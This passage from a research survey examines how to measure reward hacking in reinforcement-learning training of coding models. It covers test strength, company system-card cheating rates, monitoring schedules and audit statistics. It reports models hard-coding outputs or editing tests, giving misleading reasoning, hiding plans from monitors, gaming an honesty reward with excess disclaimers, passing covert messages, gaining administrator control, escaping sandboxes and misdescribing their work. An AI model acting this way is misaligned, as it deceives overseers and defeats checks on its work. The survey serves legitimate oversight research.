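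Partial credit also depends on which tests a suite contains. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that one challenging test or a hundred trivial ones can cover the same function. A program that passes 99% of its tests may therefore have failed the only important one.

In the runs Zhang studied, the incorrect solutions that passed the incomplete tests looked like honest attempts, and only further tests showed they were wrong. Reading the responses for visible patterns would therefore miss most of them.

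### Experiments in which better tests helped

Several other studies compared training a model with weaker tests and with stronger ones, and the stronger tests led to better held-out results. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) and *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) both trained Qwen3-4B on contest problems. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did the same with Qwen3-32B. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to fix bugs in real software projects, which can take an agent up to 100 turns.

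The table gives the percentage of held-out problems solved. The first three studies used versions of LiveCodeBench and the last used SWE-bench Verified, so only the differences within each row are comparable.

| Study | Model | Weaker tests | Stronger tests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 37.0 | 39.4 | 2.5 |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 57.3 | 59.1 | 1.8 |
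| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 65.4 | 67.8 | 2.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 55.5 (best through step 350) | 59.1 (step 200) | 3.6 |

In the first study, training with the weaker tests left the model slightly below its untrained score of 38.5. But with only 105 held-out problems, a difference of 2.5 points is fewer than three problems. The gap was larger when He and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of ten responses was correct. By that measure, the model scored 64.8% with the stronger tests and 57.1% with the weaker ones, a difference of eight problems. They compared each run's best checkpoint from the first 100 steps and reported no repeat runs.

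He and colleagues' weaker tests were also much worse than MBPP's. When they tried their weaker and stronger tests on programs by another Qwen model, 39% of the programs that the weaker tests accepted were wrong, rising to 82% on the hardest problems. In the MBPP runs, only about 7% of the rewarded responses were both disputed and actually wrong. The weaker tests also rejected 21% of correct programs, compared with 8% for the stronger ones, so the better result with the stronger tests could come partly from rejecting fewer correct programs.

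Fu and colleagues used 16 tests per problem in both runs, so the number of tests can't explain their result. But they chose 3,000 training problems separately for each run, after excluding those that the model never solved under that run's tests. The two models therefore trained on somewhat different problems. Their results differed mostly on medium and hard problems, since the untrained model already solved nearly all the easy ones.

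In the Qwen3-32B study, test suites designed to be stronger didn't reliably train better models. The best suite came from writing almost correct programs and then generating tests to make them fail. Three other methods of improving or generating tests, including a reimplementation of He and colleagues' method, ended within one point of the original tests.

### The clearest case for stronger tests

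Liu and colleagues provide the best contrary evidence, because their two runs used the same 4,889 tasks and differed only in the tests. They began with 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual checks. An auditing agent working from the bug report alone could write a plausible but wrong patch that earned full reward on nearly a third of them. They then strengthened the tests for those tasks. The reference fix still had to pass, and each new test had to follow from the bug report or established public behavior.

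In *Arctic-SWE*, the run with the stronger tests had higher held-out accuracy at every step compared, but the run with the weaker tests mastered more of its training tasks. By step 250, the weaker-test run had mastered 40.9% of its tasks, meaning that all eight responses in a group had passed, while the other run had mastered 29.0%. Most of the paper's comparisons used one random seed, so the size of the held-out advantage is uncertain.

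That result is a good reason to distrust comparisons based on reward alone. *ATGen* (2025), for instance, supports its test generator by showing that training reward was higher with it than with rival generators. But the reward in each run came from that generator's own tests, so a higher reward could mean a better model or easier tests.

The gap can also widen for a reason unrelated to the tests, when a model forgets tasks that have left the training pool. In a longer run on carefully selected tasks, Liu and colleagues saw held-out accuracy peak at 64.2% at step 250 and fall by 8.6 points over the next 200 steps, while training reward barely moved. Tasks left the pool once the model had mastered them, but the reward curve kept counting them as solved. When the researchers retested the model on a sample of those tasks, its average score was about 0.95 at step 350 and 0.85 at step 500. A 9-billion-parameter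 model trained on the same tasks showed almost no such forgetting.

### Size, task length and training length

Model size doesn't clearly explain why the results differ. Weak tests did little harm at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and apparently more at 4 billion, yet most of the suites tried at 32 billion gave nearly equivalent results. None of these experiments trained several sizes of one model with the same pair of test suites.

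Stronger models may write errors that are harder to recognize. In an exploratory check, Zhang had DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs without running them. When small models had written the code, it ranked a correct program above an incorrect one that had passed the tests about 89% of the time. On its own code, the figure was 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two sets of programs differed, so the drop doesn't show that models are especially bad at recognizing their own mistakes.

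Task length fits the results better. The difference was smallest on short functions, larger on contest problems and largest on real software projects. Longer programs have more behavior for tests to miss. Zhang cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by 28 points for each tenfold increase in code size. But the studies also differ in their models, tests and training methods, so task length is only a plausible explanation.

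Training length could still explain why the contest studies found differences within 100 steps and Zhang found none after 400, because the number of responses per step varies between studies. Zhang's 2,821 disputed responses were 8.82% of the total, which implies about 32,000 responses across five runs, or only 16 per step. Each problem therefore came up about three times. If the batch size of 128 in *Klear-CodeTest* counts problems, as is usual, its 65 steps produced about 133,000 responses. Even Zhang's 800-step runs were short by comparison, so a much longer run on MBPP could still show a difference.

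The proportion of tasks with bad tests may matter more than any of these. Every task in Liu and colleagues' comparison had tests known to accept a wrong patch, while Zhang's audit flagged fewer than a third of the MBPP problems. Liu and colleagues also removed a task from training once all eight responses passed. With weak tests, that rule can remove a task before the model has learned to do it. This would lower held-out accuracy even if the model never became more likely to write wrong programs that pass the tests.

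## What have AI companies reported from their own training runs?

No major AI company appears to have published training reward alongside an independent grade for the coding run of a released model. Companies have instead described cheating they noticed during training and reported how often their finished models cheat. These reports are good evidence that reward hacking happens in commercial training, but they don't show how much of the reward came from cheating.

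The nearest published examples come from DeepSeek and Tülu 3. DeepSeek plotted reward against Codeforces scores, but for a run that used a neural reward model. The Tülu 3 plots cover only math and instructions with checkable constraints.

### Trends during training

The Qwen team at Alibaba has published a figure that plots the score of its coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, on SWE-bench Verified against training steps, with and without a tool that blocks reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the figure. An agent that can reach GitHub, where the benchmark's projects publish their code, may be able to look up the real fix. When the Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, the agents tried other commands to get around this.

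Rogero takes the figure as some evidence that training reinforces successful cheating. But both curves are benchmark scores, so neither shows the training reward. The score without the blocker may not be an independent grade either. If the agents could reach GitHub during the test, that score would rise whether they fixed more bugs or copied more fixes.

According to Rogero, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 model on assumptions about what users, developers and the grading algorithm each preferred, then tested what it did when human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model favored the grader more strongly the later in training they tested it. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking, which means a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This trend doesn't measure the grader gap, because a reward-seeking model may still solve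 every problem correctly if nothing else earns reward.

### What exposed the cheating

Claude Sonnet 3.7 usually tried several general solutions to a coding task first. After repeated failures, it sometimes wrote code that returned the value a test expected, or edited the test to match its own output. In the model's system card (its release safety report), Anthropic attributes this behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing missed the behavior because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers, models that label text, found it in the training transcripts. Anthropic later acknowledged that it hadn't detected the tendency until late in training.

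The classifiers detected reward hacking only on certain tasks. When Anthropic ran similar classifiers over the model's reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts, it found none.

The reasoning could also be misleading. In another test from the same card, Anthropic added a snippet of grader code that revealed the answer to a multiple-choice question. When this made the model switch to that answer, the code essentially never appeared in its reasoning as the cause.

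The reasoning of OpenAI's models was more explicit about cheating, at least at first. Rogero reproduces examples from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) that contain plans to cheat during training. One plan was to "circumvent verify to always return true". Another was to skip the actual work, because some tests only called the main function and checked what it returned. A monitoring model can flag such plans in far more transcripts than people could read.

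But when developers make the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the monitor, like any other grader, is no longer independent, and models can learn to hide their plans while continuing to cheat. In 2026, Anthropic built a classifier to catch models trying to escape their training environments and modified it to avoid rewarding evasion. The company also discovered that misconfigured software had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the model's reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could also teach models to hide their plans.

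Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a company intervening in a run. In February 2026, during reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model had begun writing these notes on tasks that didn't. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits.

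In this case, odd text in the responses revealed the problem. Anthropic's account includes no reward or accuracy figures for the three days, so readers can't tell whether the model was solving fewer problems or just presenting its work differently.

By that spring, Anthropic was automatically reviewing every training environment before and during runs, but it was adding environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration.

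That figure can't be converted into an accepted-error share, because a flagged environment might have rewarded cheating thousands of times or never, and some flagged environments had other faults. Some flawed environments also went undetected, and human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer.

Rogero recounts that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for over two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out in early July 2026 because a system crashed, then patched the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the software management system. An additional grader that checked only the final answers might not have detected any of this.

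### Training on known loopholes

Anthropic has also deliberately trained models on hackable environments. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used 80 of the company's environments in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. Monitoring had detected models cheating on some of them during real training runs, and reviewers had found that the others could be exploited.

The resulting model learned to cheat, and in simulated cybersecurity tests it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint it started from never carried out unauthorized attacks. Qi and colleagues think ordinary training without their precautions could plausibly produce a similar model. The experiment probably overstates the risk, because every environment in it was known to be hackable, while Anthropic flagged only a minority of its production environments.

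In tests without a clear grader or a rewarded way to misbehave, the same model appeared well behaved. An earlier Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. According to Rogero, learning to reward hack greatly increased deception and sabotage of safety research, and later training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Tests of a finished model can therefore easily miss behavior it learned in training.

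### Cheating rates in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic published cheating rates from several tests, beginning with the Claude 4 system card in 2025. The two main behaviors it counted as cheating were hard-coding, which means writing a solution that directly outputs the expected values, and special-casing, which means writing one that fits only particular tests. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model cheated, including figures Anthropic added for Claude Opus 4.1.

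| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks prone to cheating, by classifier | 44 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Tasks prone to cheating, by hidden tests | 23 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Impossible tasks, no warning | 78 | 51 | 51 | 52 |
| Impossible tasks, warned not to cheat | 80 | 7 | 19 | 18 |
| First training environment, by classifier | 54 | 13 | 15 | 10 |
| Second training environment, by classifier | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

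The first two rows use the same set of tasks, but between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, cheating fell by about 90% according to the classifier and only by about half according to the hidden tests.

If both methods graded the same solutions, at least 21 of every 100 Sonnet 3.7 solutions passed the hidden tests even though the classifier flagged them. These could be false alarms, or programs that contained both hard-coded values and a working algorithm. For Sonnet 4, at least 8 of every 100 solutions failed the hidden tests without being flagged. Some of these were probably ordinary mistakes, and others may have been tricks that the classifier missed. Anthropic calls both the classifier's flag rate and the hidden-test failure rate hack rates.

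The choice of tasks also favors the newer models. Anthropic picked problems from its training data on which Sonnet 3.7 had shown some tendency to cheat, after checking that they could be solved honestly. A different model would probably cheat less on those problems even if it cheated as often as Sonnet 3.7 overall, because it would tend to cheat on different ones.

The impossible tasks contain a hidden obstacle, such as a faulty test or a missing dependency. In one, a test expected an integral to equal 0.152621, but the correct value is about 0.8427. Without a warning, Opus 4 wrote a correct program and then added a special case that scaled the result to match the test. After a warning, it left the program correct and reported the faulty test. If a task like this were used in training, any response that earned the reward would be an accepted error.

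Anthropic originally reported that, when warned, Opus 4 cheated on 5% of impossible tasks and Sonnet 4 on 10%, but it later corrected these rates to 19% and 7%. The text under the corrected table still says the warning reduced Opus 4's cheating more than ninefold and suggests that Opus 4 is easier to steer than Sonnet 4. Under the corrected rates, the reduction is less than threefold for Opus 4 and about sevenfold for Sonnet 4, so Sonnet 4 appears easier to steer.

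The last two rows come closest to measuring training itself. The first environment shows that cheating can be very common in one place and rare in another. But a classifier's cheating rate isn't an accepted-error share, because some cheating may have failed to earn the reward.

Anthropic ran its cheating evaluations throughout the training of the Claude 4 models as an early warning system. It must therefore have rates from several points in those runs, but their system card gives only one figure per model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes tests of dangerous capabilities on several snapshots from different stages of training, but it presents results from the final model unless it specifies otherwise.

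### Later cards use different tests

*Reward Hacking*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives the model's reward-hacking rates on impossible coding problems as 37.5% without a warning and 20.0% with one. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. In the 2025 table, the rate for Opus 4.1 fell much more with a warning than it did for Opus 4.6 here. Warnings may have worked better on Opus 4.1, or the problems or the wording of the warning may have changed in between.

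All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if Anthropic had made 40 attempts per setting. In that case, 45.0% and 37.5% would differ by only three attempts, and the improvement without a warning could easily be due to chance.

By October 2026, Anthropic (2026) was highlighting different measures in its public summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one test, the model gets programming tasks whose solutions it can find on the computer, for instance in a newer version of the software. The test measures how often the model uses the solution without telling the user. A model that copies the solution and says so would do well on this test, while a hidden-test audit would count the copied solution as correct whether or not the model disclosed it.

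Another measure comes from training exercises in which Claude hid code changes from the automated grader so that its work would pass. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 records of those sessions and asked it to summarize the work, and it mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. This measures how often the model discloses hidden changes, not how often it hides them. Neither this measure nor the previous one can extend the 2025 table.

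### Rates from finished models

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time, and Grok 4.7 50.9%.

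The gap between the best and worst models is too large to be due to chance. The differences among the best are less certain, because a model that always cheated on one of the 25 equally weighted scenarios and never on the others would score 4%.

Gray Swan also defines reward hacking broadly. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was using. That is harmful, but it may be more an example of carelessness than of exploiting a grader.

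The tracker compares finished models from different companies, so it doesn't show whether cheating declined during any model's training. Suppose two finished models both cheat on 5% of test tasks. One may have cheated at that rate throughout training, while the other may have reached 40% halfway through, before its developer repaired the environments and trained the model not to cheat. The reward curve could have greatly overstated the second model's progress for much of its training, and the final rate wouldn't show this. Showing a trend would require running the same test on checkpoints from one run, and showing a grader gap would also require the reward at each checkpoint.

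Reward hacking rates in finished models also vary widely with the test. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models from four companies, and Rogero notes that models that behaved well on the benchmark's standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one coding benchmark, far above its rates in Anthropic's tests.

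Newer models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

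The researcher calls these results very tentative, and they come from one environment. On a wider set of tests, though, Opus 5.5 cheated roughly 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 roughly 10%, while Gray Swan gave the two models the same score. Fable 5.2 had also misdescribed some of its solutions so convincingly that peralice at first mistook the grader's correct verdicts for false alarms.

Companies' pre-release tests have the same limits. After Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added a test in which a security exercise is misconfigured and has no permitted solution.

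## How much does the second curve cost, and how often should it be measured?

A developer can send responses the model wrote during training to an independent grader, which requires only grading. Testing the model on held-out problems requires sampling new responses as well as grading them. Regrading measures the grader gap, but a generalization gap shows up only on held-out problems, so most developers will want to do some of each.

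### What each measurement costs

A run that samples 8 responses to each of 128 problems per step produces 102,400 responses over 100 steps. Answering 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each adds 16,000 responses, or 15.6%. Answering 30 contest problems 32 times each adds 960, or 0.9%.

These percentages are based on the number of responses, and sampling is only part of the cost of training. For Xiaomi's largest new model, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that sampling accounts for 43.8% of the cost of reinforcement learning, weight updates for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%. At those proportions, sampling the 16,000 extra responses would add about 7% to the cost of the 100 steps, and grading them would add another 2%. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a training stage in which sampling took 81% to 87% of the time, so the same evaluation would add about 13% to the time.

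Longer responses further increase the compute needed. *From Accuracy to Robustness* let the model write up to about 8,000 tokens in training and 16,000 on the tests. A few very long responses can also cause delays. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, the larger model averaged about 3,700 tokens per response, but some responses reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the time.

In a small run, evaluation can require more responses than training. In *PocketRL*, Chung and Du (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter math model on one consumer graphics card for $4.71, not including evaluation. Each training step used 128 responses, and they tested the model on 1,547 questions every 50 steps. If each test used eight responses per question, as their reported scores do, it took 12,376 responses, almost twice the 6,400 used in the 50 training steps between tests.

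*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) reports the GPU-hours used to train and evaluate two coding models. Training the smaller model took 720 GPU-hours, while one evaluation took 10 on LiveCodeBench and 20 on TACO, another set of programming problems. For the larger model, the corresponding figures were 960, 16 and 32. Ten evaluations on both sets would add 42% to the smaller model's training compute and 50% to the larger one's, though these evaluations also had the models write tests.

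How long regrading takes depends almost entirely on the grader. Over 150 steps of an earlier stage in *CantoneseLLM v2*, computing the rewards took 0.003 hours, or about 11 seconds. A second grader that fast could mark every training response. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a small judging model added 25.7% to training time, even though it checked only the answers that the rules had rejected.

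Rajan spent $45.88 on model calls to compare 873 patches with known fixes, or about 5 cents each, not counting the computing time to run the code. At that price, 300 responses would cost about $16 and all 102,400 about $5,400. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel that requires three calls to frontier models for each rubric criterion. With ten criteria per rubric, grading 300 responses would take 9,000 calls at each checkpoint.

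### How many responses and problems are enough

Suppose an independent grader finds that 5% of 1,000 independently sampled responses are accepted errors. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 3.8% to 6.5%.

If 300 audited responses contain no errors, the true error rate $p$ could still be close to 1%. The chance of no errors is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The formula above would wrongly give a standard error of zero here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points. In the example run, an error rate of 1% would mean about 1,000 accepted errors every 100 steps.

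The sampling error in held-out accuracy comes partly from the choice of problems and partly from the responses sampled. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. With $N$ problems and $K$ responses to each,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + v/K}{N}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of pass rates across problems and $v$ is the average variance of a single verdict on a given problem.

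For 30 contest problems with an average pass rate of 50% and a σ of 0.35, $v$ is about 0.13. The standard error is 9.1 points with one response per problem and 6.5 with 32. More responses per problem can never bring it below 0.35/√30, or 6.4 points. Spreading the same 960 responses over 960 different problems would reduce it to 1.6 points. Good new problems are harder to get than new responses, which is presumably why developers keep using small contests.

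A larger sample does not correct the independent grader's mistakes. Rajan's estimate that 6.9% of patches were wrong fixes has a 95% interval of 5.4% to 8.7%. Auditing thousands more patches would narrow that interval but would not resolve the disagreement between the reviewing models.

A single run also doesn't show how much a repeat would differ. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model three times with the same settings and estimated the accuracy each run was approaching. The estimates varied by up to 1.5 points in either direction, so the researchers treat differences of less than 2 points between training methods as noise.

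### Comparing checkpoints on the same problems

The 6.4-point standard error applies to the model's accuracy on contest problems in general. A developer can measure improvement since the last checkpoint much more precisely by comparing the two checkpoints problem by problem, because a hard problem is usually hard for both. If the changes in pass rate have a standard deviation of 0.15 across the 30 problems, the average change has a standard error of about 2.7 points, compared with about 9 points if each checkpoint were scored on a different set of 30.

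Wang estimates that without pairing, two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, for the difference to be significant. Pairing and averaging over many responses reduce this to between 2 and 4 points. In another example, pairing the SWE-bench Verified results of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint put them 1.7 standard errors apart. Averaging each run over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging over checkpoints requires no extra sampling, but it would blur a sudden collapse.

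A smooth accuracy curve can give false confidence. Wang points out that if the curve uses the same questions at every checkpoint, the only noise it shows is prediction noise. A different set of questions might shift the whole curve up or down, or change its shape.

The grader gap is also a paired comparison, because both graders mark the same responses. If 5% of 1,000 responses are wrong but accepted by the training grader, and 2% are correct but rejected, the gap is 3 points with a standard error of 0.8 points. If the graders had marked separate samples of 1,000 responses each, the standard error could be as high as 2.2 points.

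### Errors that come in clusters

The audit calculations assume that responses are independent, but responses to the same problem often succeed or fail together. In the MBPP runs, for instance, 18 of 250 problems produced about half of the disputed responses. If 1,000 audited responses consist of 8 for each of 125 problems, and the grader wrongly accepts every response to some problems and none to the others, the standard error in the 5% example is 1.9 points instead of 0.7. Under the same assumption, 300 clean responses to only 30 problems would give an upper bound of about 9.5% instead of 1%.

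Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_{i \neq j} (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score of response $i$ in cluster $c$, $\bar{s}$ is the average score, and $n$ is the number of responses. The added term is positive when scores in the same cluster tend to be high or low together. For an audit, it is easier to take at most one response per problem.

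Problems can also be clustered, for example when they come from the same contest or software project. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, and that some benchmarks draw on only 2 to 10 sources. The 49 tasks in Rajan's main experiment came from two projects, so adding tasks from those projects would reveal little about how well tests work in other projects.

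### False alarms from repeated checks

A developer who checks often will eventually see a gap that arose by chance. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, 20 checks have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Reusing the same problems makes the checks less independent and lowers this figure somewhat.

A simple safeguard is to repeat any alarming check on fresh responses, preferably to different problems, and to act only if the result holds up. A false alarm must then occur twice, which lowers the chance to 0.25% per check and about 5% over 20 checks. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects paired comparison to a single test of whether any of several models differ. That test needs results from all the checkpoints, so it would suit an analysis of a finished run better than an alarm during one.

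Choosing the best checkpoint also favors longer runs, because they have more chances to produce a lucky score. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports runs that stopped at 180, 230 and 312 steps because computing time was limited. It compares training methods using only checkpoints up to step 180. But it had no separate validation problems, so each checkpoint was picked by the same scores the paper reports.

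### What a check every 100 steps would miss

If reward hacking can begin at any step, checking every 100 steps leaves it unnoticed for 50 steps on average, even if the next check always detects it. In the runs by Wu and Tang, models began to tamper successfully from about step 25, so a check at step 100 would have come about 75 steps late.

Qwen3-4B began cheating on LeetCode problems after 80 to 100 steps. If accuracy were checked every 100 steps, the check at step 100 might have found little or nothing wrong. By the next check, at step 200, the model was cheating on 79% of evaluation problems.

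In the math and science runs in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, reward and the independent score separated later, at about steps 450, 400 and 200. With checks every 100 steps, the next check in the first run would have come at step 500, about 50 steps after the separation, and the model wrote about 410,000 responses in that time. In the other two runs, the checks at steps 400 and 200 would have fallen just as the curves began to separate. Those checks could easily have looked normal, leaving the problem unnoticed for another 100 steps.

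A small audit is unlikely to catch a hack before it spreads. Qwen3-4B initially tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its responses, and a sample of 300 responses has a 24% chance of containing at least one such attempt. Running the real tests on every response would catch any attempt that succeeded.

*SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode problems and found that when detectable cheating takes off depends on the training settings and chance, as well as the model's initial tendency to cheat. Cheating starts sooner when the model writes more responses per problem. The paper also predicted the onset without carrying out the planned run, with a median error of 11.3%, or about 11 steps for cheating that begins at step 100. A developer could schedule extra checks around the predicted step, although this would not help with a kind of hack that nobody can yet detect.

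Steps are also a poor unit for comparing measurement schedules, because a single step can take hours. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a ByteDance model on programming problems with 512 responses per step. Once responses averaged about 100,000 tokens, each step took around 4 hours on 256 GPUs. Checking every 100 steps would then leave about 17 days between measurements. Checking every 10 steps would shorten that to 40 hours, and sampling one response to each of their 456 validation problems would add only about 9% to the number of responses generated.

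At the other extreme, *MiMo-V2.6* used about 25,000 responses per step. An evaluation with 16,000 responses would add about 64% to the sampling if run after every step, but only about 6% if run after every ten. The interval is better set by the number of training responses, or by how much computing time the developer is willing to lose, than by the number of steps.

### Published schedules

The table lists how many problems each study used per check and how often it ran one. The last column gives the largest possible 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for a score on new problems of the same kind. This margin assumes the problems are independent and depends only on how many there are.

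| Study | Problems per check | Steps between checks | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* | 51,713 | 10 | ±0.4 |
| Chung and Du | 1,547 | 50 | ±2.5 |
| Khatri and colleagues | 1,000 | 100 | ±3.1 |
| *From Accuracy to Robustness* | 1,000 training problems | Not stated | ±3.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 456 | Not stated | ±4.6 |
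| Mahmoud and colleagues | 300 in each field | 25 | ±5.7 |
| Hu and colleagues | 163 | 25 | ±7.7 |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | About 112 | Not stated | ±9.3 |

The MiMo entry refers to MiMo's published curve on DeepSWE, and the task count comes from Rajan's audit of that benchmark. The first margin is too small for the search-agent researchers' reported score, because that score gives seven benchmarks equal weight and the smaller ones are noisier.

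Khatri and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 1,000 held-out problems every 100 training steps. Most of their runs used 768 responses per training step, so these checks increased the number of responses sampled by about 21%. Their longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours over 7,400 steps, or about 1,350 GPU-hours between checks.

The held-out problems came from the same dataset as the training problems, which limits what the curve can show. In runs with small batches, accuracy on the held-out problems kept improving after progress on other benchmarks had stalled. A developer therefore also needs some problems from other sources.

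Five of the eight studies used their checks mainly to track accuracy under the usual kind of grader, which would not expose a grader gap. *MiMo-V2.6* also describes regular audits of training responses for reward hacking, in which confirmed cases stayed below 2%, but it doesn't report how often the audits were done or how many responses they covered.

### A tiered schedule

None of these studies compares complete schedules, so the one below is an untested inference from their results. It applies to the example run with 1,024 responses per step.

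At every step, the developer regrades 20 training responses, each to a different problem. Once cheating reaches 5% of responses, the developer has a 95% chance of finding at least one case within three steps, provided the independent grader recognizes it. If the training grader already accepts a steady 5% of wrong responses, one more case is weak evidence of a change. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would then take about 500 regraded responses before the change and 500 after it, or 25 steps' worth each. The sample should also include rejected responses, so that changes in wrong rejections don't hide changes in wrong acceptances. If the independent grader takes as little compute as a short test suite, it can grade every response.

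The model answers the same 1,000 held-out problems once each every 25 steps, starting from step 0. This adds 3.9% to the sampling, compared with 15.6% for 16 responses per problem every 100 steps. If pass rates vary as in the contest example, the average of four such checks has a standard error of about 1.2 points, compared with 1.1 points for one 16-response evaluation. A sudden drop would also show up sooner. The developer should reserve a separate set of problems for the final score.

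The most expensive grader, whether a panel of models or a person, marks a few hundred responses at the start and again whenever a gap appears and persists on a repeat check. Other good reasons to use it are a sudden jump in reward and a reversal in the self-internalization gap, which Mahmoud and colleagues compute from the model's own probabilities. It should also do a few audits when nothing looks wrong, because the cheaper independent grader may be making the same mistakes as the training grader.

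Saving checkpoints more often than testing them makes it easier to find when a problem began. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes runs with checkpoints saved every 2, 5 or 10 steps and cautions that saving less often can miss intermediate levels of reward. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 GiB, so saving them every 10 steps over a 500-step run requires roughly 700 GiB. If accuracy is fine at step 400 and poor at step 500, testing a checkpoint near the midpoint, then repeating this on the half that contains the drop, locates the drop to within 10 steps in at most four evaluations.

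For a grader gap, the developer can regrade saved training responses from the relevant steps instead of sampling new ones. Locating the change precisely could save a lot of computing time. For example, Anthropic discarded three days of training after noticing a problem in Mythos Preview.

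## Can the independent grades be used to correct training?

Independent grades can be used to correct training, at least in small experiments. The mildest method uses the independently graded accuracy curve to decide when to stop a run or which checkpoint to keep, without changing the updates. Stronger methods feed the grades into the reward or the update. These methods have stopped reward hacking that ordinary training made worse, but they need many more audits than monitoring does, and a grader that shapes the reward is no longer independent of it.

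### Choosing a checkpoint

Keeping the checkpoint with the highest held-out score biases that score upward. Suppose 20 consecutive checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60%, and the developer tests each on the same 1,000 problems, with one response per problem. If the problems vary in difficulty as much as in the earlier contest example, sampling gives each score a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the highest of the 20 scores will average about 62%. With 16 responses per problem, that average falls to about 60.5%.

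A second bias is that the chosen checkpoint may happen to suit those particular problems, and more sampling doesn't remove it. The bias gets worse if the developer also uses those problems to choose the learning rate or the training data. Testing the final choice once on reserved problems avoids both biases, provided the developer doesn't choose again after seeing the result.

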